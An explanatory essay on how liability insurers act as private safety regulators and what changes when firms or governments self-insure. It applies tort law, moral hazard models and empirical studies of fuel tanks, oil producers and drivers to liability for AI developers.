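# Insurers as private safety regulators, and what changes when governments self-insure

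## Liability, insurance and self-insurance

Under a liability insurance contract, a company pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay the damages the company comes to owe to people it has harmed. The main purpose is to spread risk, since a loss that would ruin one firm costs each of a thousand firms very little. But an insurer that has to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. Legal scholars and economists have long debated whether this makes insurers private safety regulators, which choose their clients, inspect them and set rules for them. The debate now extends to companies that build artificial intelligence. Some of the largest organisations, however, buy little or no insurance, which leaves insurers little or no chance to regulate them. Very rich firms can pay for their own accidents, and governments commonly do.

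### From an accident to a claim

A hypothetical accident helps distinguish liability, insurance and self-insurance. A software company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and a warehouse operator uses it to run the refrigeration plant of a cold store. The agent misreads a faulty sensor and opens a valve, releasing ammonia that drifts across the next street. Several residents are hospitalized, and the food in the store spoils.

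The residents could sue the warehouse operator, the company that sold the agent and, if a different firm built the underlying AI model, that firm too. The liability rule determines what they must prove. Under negligence, they must show fault. American law imposes a general duty of reasonable care towards anyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, applies that duty to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that was careless in building, storing or releasing a system may have to pay for the resulting injuries and property damage. The residents would need to identify a specific failure, for instance that the seller never tested its agent with a broken sensor when a careful seller would have.

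That can be hard to do with a system whose workings nobody can fully trace. According to an abstract in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, many scholars of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) have concluded that this opacity will ordinarily prevent victims from proving negligence, and that commercial sellers of AI should therefore pay regardless of fault. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rather keep negligence as the main rule and improve it. Courts would borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product law, which lets them infer a defect from how a product failed, and would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries that negligence law now covers poorly.

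Strict liability applies regardless of fault. Courts impose it on activities that are uncommon and stay dangerous however careful people are. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Under product liability, a milder version, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains how this works under the European Union's new directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and it also lets claimants pursue importers and, in some cases, distributors and online platforms. However, only natural persons can claim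 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). In Europe, the residents could therefore use the directive against the agent's seller, but the warehouse operator would have to rely on its contract or on negligence to recover the value of the food.

Britain's Law Commission opened a consultation on a similar change in October 2026. The same month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing back separate liability rules for AI.

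### Who pays, layer by layer

Suppose the residents win $120 million from the agent's seller. The seller's insurance policy has a deductible of $2 million, which the seller must pay itself, and a limit of $50 million above that, which is the most the insurer will pay. The insurer has bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to cover any part of a single loss beyond $10 million. The seller can pay another $45 million itself before it goes bankrupt.

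| Part of the loss | Who bears it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | The seller | $2 million |
| Cover up to the limit | The insurer | $10 million |
| Cover up to the limit | The reinsurer, by reimbursing the insurer | $40 million |
| Above the limit | The seller, from its remaining assets | $45 million |
| What is left | The residents | $23 million |

In general, for a loss *L*, a deductible *d*, a limit *m* and remaining assets *A*, the victims' uncompensated loss is *L* − *d* − *m* − *A*, or zero if that figure is negative. The seller loses the same $47 million whether the damages are $97 million or ten times as much. Economists call a firm in that position judgment-proof, and its indifference to the size of a very large accident is a standard reason for requiring firms to insure.

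The reinsurer has no contract with the residents. The insurer owes the full $50 million under the policy and then collects $40 million from the reinsurer, so reinsurance mainly allows it to take on a client whose worst accident would otherwise use up too much of its capital. Public regulators monitor that capital closely, and the European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

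That figure comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), a long study of whether insurers could discipline AI developers. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that stands to gain if the idea becomes popular, though Trout says AIUC did not fund the research.

Limits are often tighter than they look. Trout distinguishes the aggregate limit, which caps everything the insurer pays during the policy period, from the limit per claim, which caps what it pays for one mistake. If a data breach at a company with a $5 million limit per claim leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for the whole breach. Exclusions, the clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover, matter even more in a disaster. Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear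 or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If the same agent had brought down a regional power grid, the second and third rows of the table would probably be empty.

Insurance also affects whom the residents sue. A lawyer who earns a fee only by winning has no reason to sue a defendant who can't pay. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, take this point from the legal scholar Stephen Yeazell, who observes that an insurance policy enables a wrongdoer with no money to pay damages.

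### The policies an AI accident could reach

Companies usually buy separate policies for different kinds of risk. The residents' injuries would fall under the seller's commercial general liability policy, which pays for bodily injury and damage to physical property. Trout expects such a policy to apply to AI mainly where an agent is part of a tangible product. A refrigeration plant seems close enough, although an insurer might dispute that.

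Technology errors and omissions insurance covers bad work. It could pay if the agent gave a customer wrong information, wrote faulty code or made a financial transaction in breach of contract, and some policies also cover intellectual property infringement. Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and attacks on computer systems, and a few policies might also cover a developer whose agent had created the security hole. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company and its managers when shareholders sue them. It would be the relevant policy if the seller's shares collapsed after the leak and investors alleged that the board had hidden earlier failures. It normally excludes fraud, but Baker and Swedloff note that the exclusion applies only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, and most such cases settle first.

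The warehouse operator may have property insurance on the spoiled food. This is first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. An insurer that has paid out can usually try to recover the money from the agent's seller.

Hardly any of these contracts were written with AI in mind. Most cover for AI losses has been silent, meaning that the older wording neither grants it nor rules it out. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, and Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the smaller AI losses seen by then. Insurers have since begun to add exclusions for AI and to sell affirmative cover, which names the AI risk.

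### What an insurer can do to its client

Baker and Swedloff sort insurers' safety work into seven categories and Trout has a similar list. For comparing insurers with governments, it is more useful to divide the work by what happens to the client:

- Refusal: the insurer turns down an applicant that it considers too dangerous, which can shut the applicant out of a market where customers or banks ask for proof of insurance.
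- Risk-based price: the insurer charges more to a client that it expects to cost more.
- Deductible: the insurer leaves the first part of every loss with the client, so that accidents still hurt.
- Conditions: the insurer makes cover depend on particular precautions, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication.
- Inspection: the insurer checks what the client actually does, by visiting a plant or by scanning its computer systems for weaknesses.
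- Safety research: insurers pay for knowledge that lowers losses across a whole line of business, such as crash ratings for cars.
- Claims investigation: the insurer finds out what caused a loss, refuses to pay if the client broke the terms, and uses what it has learned when it next sets prices and conditions.

If the seller of the refrigeration agent has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs its insurer the full $50 million, the insurer must charge $500,000 a year to cover expected claims, before expenses and profit. If a second sensor would halve that chance, an insurer that knows this can offer up to $250,000 off the premium. A seller who can fit the sensor for less than the discount then has a reason to do so before any accident happens. An insurer that cannot tell a careful seller from a careless one will charge both the same, which removes this incentive.

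Some insurers go further and lobby for stricter laws. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites American car insurers, who pressed for compulsory airbags.

Public inspectors and private consultants can do several of these things too, but Baker and Swedloff argue that insurers differ in backing their advice with money. A consultant whose advice turns out badly pays only if somebody proves negligence, whereas an insurer pays for the covered loss whatever it advised. In the Cato Institute's *How insurance substitutes regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the related argument that setting safety rules takes information, and that officials on average have no advantage in gathering it and earn nothing extra for doing it well. Both arguments describe what insurers have reason to do, but don't show that they do it. Insured clients may also take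 less care because they know that someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard.

### Four ways to go without an outside insurer

Self-insurance means bearing one's own losses instead of paying an outsider to bear them. In its simplest form, a rich firm keeps the risk itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used its own resources to help fund a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Such a firm bears every dollar of a loss until its money runs out, and some developers could now absorb very large losses before that happened. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 stock-market filing as showing $131 billion on hand.

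An organisation may keep a risk because it cannot buy enough cover. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident (quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). By late 2025, OpenAI had reportedly found cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one source told the Financial Times that the true figure was much lower. Insurance Journal (2025), which relayed the story, added that OpenAI had considered setting investors' money aside and had discussed a captive insurer.

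A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which keeps the money separate from the rest of the business and uses it to pay claims. Google and Microsoft already have captives, according to Trout. A captive formally has an underwriter, a price and a policy like any other insurer, but its owner is also its only client, and Trout doubts that it could ever be a real check on the parent. A mutual also belongs to the policyholders it insures, but it has many of them. They pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others watched, and no single member controls the board.

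The state can also pay for its own accidents. When a ministry operates a dangerous system and the law allows victims to claim, the money comes from public funds, and there may be no insurance policy, premium or limit. A treasury is very unlikely to run out of money, so the last row of the table should be empty unless the law caps or blocks the claim.

Finally, a state can indemnify a private firm, which means promising to pay its losses or liabilities. The firm keeps running the system and earning from it while the public carries the risk. A backstop is more limited, because the government pays only for losses above what private insurance covers. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and pulled back from terrorism risks, the American government provided subsidised insurance and reinsurance. Where private insurers still cover the first layer of losses, they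 have some reason to care how their clients behave, but under a complete indemnity no private insurer has money at stake.

If the cold store belonged to an army and the defence ministry's own engineers had built the agent, the ministry could still inspect the plant, attach conditions to the agent's use and pay for safety research, since each of these needs only an order and a budget. It is much less clear who could refuse the ministry, what bill would rise if its engineers neglected safety, or whose money a deductible would take. Which of the seven tools has a working counterpart when a treasury pays?

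## How an insurer can make its client safer or more careless

Many economists expect insurance to make people more careless, a problem known as moral hazard. Joseph Stiglitz, quoted in Ben-Shahar and Logue's Cato Institute article, said in 1983 that the problem grows as insurance covers more of the loss. An insurer's safety work, however, encourages clients to be more careful. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the client stood to lose before buying insurance and how well the insurer can observe the client's precautions.

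### A firm that cannot pay for its worst accident

Suppose a firm spends *x* a year on precautions, and that *p*(*x*), the yearly probability of an accident, falls as *x* rises. An accident does harm *L*. Society bears the cost of the precautions as well as the harm, so the best level of care from its point of view minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*L*.

The firm is legally liable for *L* but owns assets worth only *A*, and nobody can collect more from it than that. It therefore minimises

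*x* + *p*(*x*)·min(*L*, *A*),

where min(*L*, *A*) is whichever of the two is smaller. If *A* is at least as large as *L*, the expressions are identical and liability alone leads the firm to take the right amount of care. If *A* is smaller, the firm ignores part of the harm and tends to spend too little. This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied with a theoretical model of accidents.

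In an invented example, an accident would do $1,000 million of harm, and the firm has $200 million. Without precautions, the risk of an accident is 2% a year. Basic care costs $1 million a year and cuts the risk to 1%, while high care costs $6 million a year and cuts it to 0.3%. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, to whoever is choosing. Premiums equal expected claims, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

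| Who chooses | No care | Basic care | High care | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 20 | 11 | 9 | High |
| Firm without insurance | 4 | 3 | 6.6 | Basic |
| Firm with full cover at a flat premium | 20 | 21 | 26 | None |
| Firm with full cover priced on care | 20 | 11 | 9 | High |
| Firm with $50m of cover priced on care | 5 | 3.5 | 6.75 | Basic |
| Agency whose losses a central fund pays | 0 | 1 | 6 | None |

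Going from basic to high care costs another $5 million and prevents $7 million of expected harm, so it benefits society overall. The uninsured firm stops at basic care because it can never lose more than $200 million, so high care would reduce its expected losses by only $1.4 million. It would need assets of about $714 million ($5 million divided by 0.007) before the extra spending paid for itself.

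Limited assets do not always make a firm less careful, according to work that Trout reviews. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that care is a little cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because part of the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims. This hardly matters when accidents are rare. At a 1% risk, a firm saves about $10,000 on $1 million of basic care. The future profits that owners forfeit when their firm fails, which Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric add to the model, may matter more. If those profits were worth $550 million in this example, the owners would have $750 million at stake and would choose high care without any insurer. But a firm already close to failure for commercial reasons may take even less care than the simple model predicts, because spending on safety brings failure closer.

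### What the insurer can see

An insurer that sells this firm full cover but cannot observe its precautions expects it to take none, and charges $20 million a year whatever the firm does. The firm then gains nothing by spending another $1 million on basic care, so it takes none, and an accident becomes twice as likely as when the firm had no insurance. More people are harmed, though they now receive full compensation.

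The usual remedy is a deductible. If the firm had to pay the first $150 million of any accident, it would return to basic care, as it would with any deductible above $100 million. No deductible could bring it to high care, because that would take $714 million, which the firm doesn't have.

If the insurer can observe care, it can charge a premium of $20 million for no care, $10 million for basic care and $3 million for high care. High care then costs the firm $9 million including the premium, and is the cheapest choice for both an insured firm and society. But the firm can also go without insurance at an expected cost of $3 million. Most of the cover would protect other people, so the firm will buy it only if a law or a customer requires it. Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that, in general, compulsory insurance tends to improve care when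 insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

The amount of cover matters as well. If the policy has a $50 million limit and its premium reflects the firm's level of care, the firm bears $250 million of the loss from each accident, $50 million through the premium and $200 million through its own assets. High care would save it $1.75 million a year compared with basic care but cost $5 million more, so the firm stays with basic care even though its insurer sees everything. The limit would have to exceed about $514 million to make high care worthwhile, so a law that requires only a small policy may leave care unchanged.

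In practice, insurers can usually observe some of a client's precautions but not all of them. An insurer might be able to check that a plant has alarms, but not whether the night shift responds to them. If the insurer can distinguish basic care from no care, but not from high care, it charges $10 million for either basic or high care. The firm then takes only basic care, as it would have without insurance.

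Even so, a crude premium can stop an activity that does more harm than good. Suppose the firm's business earns $5 million a year before precautions and accidents. Uninsured, the firm would carry on, because precautions and accidents cost it only $3 million, although society loses at least $9 million. With compulsory full cover, it would close. Trout similarly argues that premiums based on the scale of a company's operations may do little to make it more careful but still discourage excessive activity. An insurer can also refuse cover. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, notes that a person cannot legally drive in most American states, or easily practise medicine or law, without liability insurance, which gives insurers some control over who may do these things.

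A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. In the example, a requirement of $715 million would lead firms to take high care without anyone inspecting them. But as Shavell acknowledges, it would also shut out a firm with $200 million whose work earned $50 million a year and was well worth the risk. The comparison changes again when precautions reduce the size of an accident instead of its probability. The firm would lose its whole $200 million whether the accident caused $1,000 million of harm or $400 million, so it would have no reason to pay for precautions that reduced the harm from the higher figure to the lower. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for this case and found that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy.

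### An agency that does not pay its own claims

Suppose a government agency takes the firm's place and a central fund pays its victims. The state as a whole can afford $1,000 million, so it is not judgment-proof. But the people who choose the precautions have to find the money for them and pay nothing for an accident, so in the model they take no care. They have the same incentives as the firm with a flat premium, though they pay no premium.

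The agency would find basic care worthwhile if an accident cost the agency itself more than $100 million, and high care if it cost more than about $714 million. A cancelled programme or the end of several careers could have the same effect, provided that the people in charge would give up as much to avoid that loss. Alternatively, the central fund could act like the observant insurer and charge the agency $20 million, $10 million or $3 million according to its care. That would produce high care if the fund could see what the agency did and if the charge reduced the money the agency had available to spend. A fund that charges everyone the same has no such effect, and Trout ranks national compensation funds of that kind as the worst form of insurance for moral hazard, acceptable only alongside strict regulation.

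The model includes only financial incentives. A minister could also order high care and send inspectors to check, and engineers may take precautions because they do not want to hurt anyone.

### The case for outsourcing safety rules

Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that insurers often know enough to behave like the observant insurer in the example, and that in some fields they regulate safety better than governments do. In the Cato Institute version, they argue that once a client has paid the year's premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident that doesn't happen. It therefore gains from preventing accidents, even though nobody would buy insurance if there were no danger. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, charge lower premiums and take customers from its rivals.

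They compare a premium that varies with care to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. A regulator typically requires a precaution of everyone or of no one, while an insurer can set a price for each level of care and let clients choose. Suppose a second firm faces the same risks but would have to spend $12 million on high care because its plant is old. Offered the same premiums, it would choose basic care, because its total cost would be $11 million instead of $15 million. This is also the better choice for society. A rule requiring high care at both firms would waste $4 million a year at the second. Some insurers do offer such choices. Ben-Shahar and Logue mention environmental insurers that take up to 30% off the premium for clients who join private management schemes with stricter codes and on-site audits.

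An insurer can also accept applicants' answers without checking them and investigate only the clients who later make a claim. If it finds an important falsehood, it cancels the policy and refuses to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue think this makes applicants more honest at a fraction of the cost of inspecting them all.

But the threat is weaker against a judgment-proof client. In the example, a firm that falsely declared high care would pay a premium of $3 million. If it took only basic care, and the insurer cancelled the policy after every accident, the firm would lose its $200 million about once in a century. Its expected cost would be $6 million a year, compared with $9 million for an honest firm with high care. Victims would again be suing a company that cannot pay. So for large accidents, somebody has to inspect the precautions beforehand, or the law has to punish the false declaration itself.

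Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that some insurance makes people careless, and that what is profitable for an insurer can differ from what is good for society. They do not claim that insurers always do better than officials.

### Copied research, thin data and better lawyers

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much less hopeful. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that most of what insurers do about safety only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes. If a deductible brings a fully covered firm back from no care to basic care, the firm is only as careful as it would have been without a policy. To count as a regulator, the insurer would have to get it to high care. Trout accepts this standard and calls an improvement over the uninsured level of care a net regulatory effect, but he thinks Abraham and Schwarcz go too far in describing a deductible as merely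 the absence of insurance. People do not respond to cover in strict proportion, and a small deductible can change their behaviour a good deal.

Abraham and Schwarcz also see competition, which Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on, as part of the problem. If an insurer spends heavily on research and teaches its clients a safer way to work, a rival that paid for none of the research can offer those safer clients a lower premium. Both arguments can be right, because competition rewards an insurer for requiring its clients to take a known precaution, such as installing a sprinkler, but discourages it from paying to discover a new one that everyone can copy. Car insurers avoided this problem by funding research jointly, but Trout regards such cooperation as the exception.

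With little data, insurers struggle to set prices in the first place. If five firms like the one in the example operate for ten years, the chance that none will have an accident is 61% with basic care and 86% with high care. An insurer that saw no accidents in that time would therefore learn very little about which level of care the firms took. It could try to model how accidents happen, as insurers do with physical models of hurricanes, but this is expensive. When a new risk is small, Trout says, insurers tend to sell limited cover and wait to learn from claims, sometimes charging too little in order to gain clients and data faster.

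A liability insurer can also reduce what it pays without reducing harm, because it pays only when a victim wins or the client settles. Suppose that for $1 million a year, lawyers could keep enough damaging information out of the record to halve what victims recover. With basic care, the firm and its insurer would then spend a total of $7 million a year: $1 million on care, $1 million on lawyers, and $5 million on claims. High care would cost them $9 million without the lawyers and $8.5 million with them. The cheapest option is therefore to hire the lawyers and take only basic care, leaving the risk at 1%, even though the insurer can see everything the firm does.

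Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail, and cites research showing that something like it has happened in cyber and employment insurance. He proposes clearer and stricter liability, because a firm that must pay for any accident it causes gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Insurers may also have a legal reason to avoid real safety work, since an injured person can sometimes sue an insurer that undertook to make its client safer and did it badly.

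In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat make the harsher criticism that insurers can profit from danger. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, they fund further attacks, which increase demand for cyber insurance. Insurers would have no customers if there were no accidents, but one insurer acting alone can do little to keep the risk high and pays for its own clients' losses in the meantime. The argument is more convincing if insurers act together. According to Trout, other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately raise risks, and insurers mostly work to lower them.

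### Trout's two-step test

In December 2025, Trout proposed a two-step test to replace the exchange of favourable and unfavourable examples. The first step is to identify what keeps firms from taking the right amount of care before they buy insurance. If courts work properly and firms can pay for the harm they do, an insurer can only add moral hazard. Insurance can help only where something already distorts a firm's choice of how much care to take. The second step is to judge whether the particular client, risk, insurer and market make the insurer likely to correct that distortion.

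Judgment-proofness is the best-known distortion. Trout adds several others, including the difficulty of profiting from safety research that competitors can copy, the expectation that the government will rescue a firm or its victims, and overconfidence. People often treat a very small risk as if it were zero. Managers who expect to change jobs in a few years have little reason to spend money preventing an accident that, if it happens at all, will probably happen after they leave. A yearly premium turns that remote loss into a cost in this year's accounts.

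If two firms are racing to release a product and the winner takes the market, an accurate premium gives neither a reason to slow down, because it costs them no more than the accidents they already expected to pay for. Trout thinks insurers can at best hold such firms to a minimum standard, by refusing cover or requiring precautions.

How much an insurer can improve safety also depends on who gets hurt. A company whose power tools injure its customers will lose sales, so it has a commercial reason to make them safer. People who live near a chemical plant can't respond to an accident by taking their business elsewhere, because they aren't its customers. Liability is therefore a larger part of a company's incentive to prevent accidents that harm outsiders, and a liability insurer can add more. Trout expects insurers to add the most where such accidents are also rare and very large (above roughly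 $100 million), since the company's assets are then most likely to run out and overconfidence is hardest to correct by experience.

Large commercial clients are easier for insurers to regulate than consumers, because one inspection can protect a lot of the insurer's money. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Injuries that take decades to appear are much harder for insurers to prevent. Many asbestos lawsuits concerned exposures in the 1950s and 1960s, and by the time an insurer could have raised the premium, the workers had already breathed in the dust and some of the firms no longer existed. Insurers also have trouble preventing deliberate attacks, because criminals adapt to the client's precautions and may demand more once they know that an insurer will pay.

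### Why mutuals and catastrophes

An insurer that covers many small risks can learn from its losses, but one that covers a few enormous risks has to study them in advance because it may not survive the first loss. Trout thinks this works best when an insurer specialises in one industry and can keep its own engineers, as the American nuclear insurers do. A specialist with few or no competitors also keeps more of the benefit of its research. He says even the critics accept that specialised insurers can be quite good at reducing losses.

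He is even more confident about mutuals, perhaps because their members gain from holding each other to high care. Using the earlier numbers, suppose five firms, each with $200 million, agree to share the cost of any member's accident equally. An accident at one firm would cost each of them $200 million, so a member thinking only of itself would still choose basic care. But if it took high care, the other four would together save $5.6 million a year. All five would vote for a rule requiring high care, because each would spend another $5 million on precautions and save $7 million in expected payments. Because they compete in the same business, they are also more likely than an outsider to notice when a member breaks the rule.

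None of the five would join voluntarily, though, because membership with high care costs $9 million a year, while going without insurance costs $3 million. Trout reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. Overconfident firms buy too little insurance, and ordinary insurers prefer to exclude catastrophes. His favourable result therefore usually depends on a government that makes insurance compulsory, sets a high limit and forbids the exclusions. If the law got these details wrong, many firms could buy policies without becoming much safer. His proposals for AI developers follow the same lines.

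The argument is weakest for disasters that nobody has imagined. In the four histories Trout examines (cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism), insurers did fairly well with known dangers that were hard to measure, but suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long closures of businesses during Covid-19. Trout replies that governments and markets did not foresee these either. That is a fair defence against the charge that insurers were unusually blind, but it gives no reason to expect them to make an unfamiliar technology safer.

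An insurer can also run out of money. Trout relies partly on the 99.5% standard in Europe's solvency rules. Under high care, the accident in the example has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, which is less than the 0.5% chance of failure the standard allows. An insurer with no other client could therefore meet the standard while holding nothing to pay for the accident. Real insurers have many clients and also answer to rating agencies, but for the rarest disasters an insurer may be as judgment-proof as the firm it is supposed to discipline.

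Trout's two main reasons for optimism are also in some tension. Insurers are supposed to correct young companies' overconfidence because insurance is an old and cautious industry, but a mutual is owned by the young companies themselves. Its members may share the same blind spots. Under negligence law they may also share an interest in low standards, since courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Trout notices a version of this second problem when he points out that a monopoly insurer could lose money by discovering a precaution that every client would then have to adopt. Strict liability largely removes the motive to keep standards low, but it doesn't correct the blind spots.

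Trout derives most of this from theory and does not estimate the size of the effects. He notes that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers succeeding as regulators involve mutuals, but firms that agree to form a mutual and submit to its inspections may already have cared more about safety.

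## What studies of insured firms have found

In the model, a firm with a flat premium took no care, while a firm whose premium depended on its precautions took high care. A policy change in Michigan came close to testing that prediction. Until 1995, the state ran a public fund that paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks and charged every filling station the same small fee. It then closed the fund to new claims, and station owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks more likely to leak. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

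### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Before 1990, nearly all underground petrol tanks were bare steel, which corrodes. In the early 1990s a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up, and a bad one could ruin a town's wells and cost more than the station would ever earn. Many owners were therefore judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they might owe. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from an insurer or a comparable state fund. Small businesses protested that private insurance was expensive or unavailable, so many states set up funds, financed mostly by a petrol tax of about one cent a gallon. Owners typically contributed $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or thirty-year-old steel.

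The funds were also lenient. In theory they covered only owners who met federal technical standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not always refuse to pay owners who fell short. Owners and state legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left polluted ground uncleaned. The official said, "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice."

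By contrast, private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. Zurich's 2004 list prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and the company added 10% to 20% for a past leak. In 1997, one of three insurers whose prices the researchers collected would not cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975.

The table gives the average number of leaks per 100 facilities each year. It leaves out 1995, when Michigan changed systems midyear.

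| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall in leaks | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal law gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. With about 26,000 facilities, that comes to some 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, the savings come to about $400 million.

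The size of the effect depends on how Michigan's leak rate would have changed without private insurance. Yin and colleagues assume it would have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's rate. If it had fallen by the same percentage instead, private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200, which is still a large effect for a change in who provides the insurance.

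About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout. In Michigan, these stations cut their tanks in service by 16%. Their number of tanks over 20 years old stayed steady, while it grew by 31% at comparable stations in Illinois. The premiums help explain why. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early, which cost about $2,700 on the researchers' assumptions. An owner covered by a state fund would have spent the same $2,700 without saving anything.

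The other half came from stations that closed. Owners shut roughly the same share of stations in Michigan as in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more often.

The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its system. The paper's margins of error are small because they account only for mistakes in recording leaks, not for the possibility that something else happened in Michigan around 1995. Michigan also had more room to improve because it started with older tanks and more leaks, and its gap with Illinois had already narrowed in 1993. Part of the benefit may also be due to timing, since many owners in Illinois waited for the federal deadline and closed their stations in 1999, while owners in Michigan had mostly closed or upgraded theirs by then.

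Owners in Michigan also gained a reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. The fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day, inspectors in both Michigan and Illinois visited 30% to 40% of facilities a year, and buyers normally tested the soil before buying a station. These are good reasons, but the researchers admit they have no hard data on hidden leaks. They wanted others to repeat the comparison in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

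Even if the whole effect is real, the study compares two kinds of insurance, so it doesn't show whether the insured owners were more careful than they would have been with no cover, which is Abraham and Schwarcz's standard. The benefit also may not have depended on the insurer being private. A state fund could charge more for old steel tanks, as Yin and colleagues recommend. As far as they knew, no state fund considered even a station's past leaks when setting its fee. The funds existed because small businesses had objected to the cost of insurance, and a fee that rose with risk would have burdened some of the same businesses most.

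### Oil producers that could go bankrupt

Small producers in the Texas oil industry could be judgment-proof, meaning they could drill, cause damage and avoid paying for it by going bankrupt. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a 2001 law required producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price on each producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental costs.

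Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their output fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks some of that production may have done more harm than good.

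This resembles the firm in the model that closed when it had to buy full cover. Much of the benefit came from changing who drilled, so the result does not measure how much more careful any given producer became. Larger firms are also an imperfect comparison group, because they gained business that small firms gave up.

Producers in Texas commonly meet the requirement with a surety bond. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the issuer of a bond can demand its money back from the producer if it has to pay for the producer's damage. A bond therefore guarantees payment without relieving the producer of the loss, and creates much less moral hazard than a liability policy. The Texas case is good evidence that making firms answerable for their worst accidents improves safety, but weaker evidence that insurance itself does.

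### Drivers, watched and unwatched

Car insurers traditionally knew a driver's age, address and accident record, but not how the person drove. In theory, insurance makes people less careful when the insurer can't see how they behave. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found signs of this in records from every American state and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made car insurance compulsory.

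Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the changes in insurance that the new insurance laws caused. Simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would have been unreliable, since dangerous roads may themselves persuade people to buy insurance. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each one-point fall in that share increased traffic deaths by about 2%.

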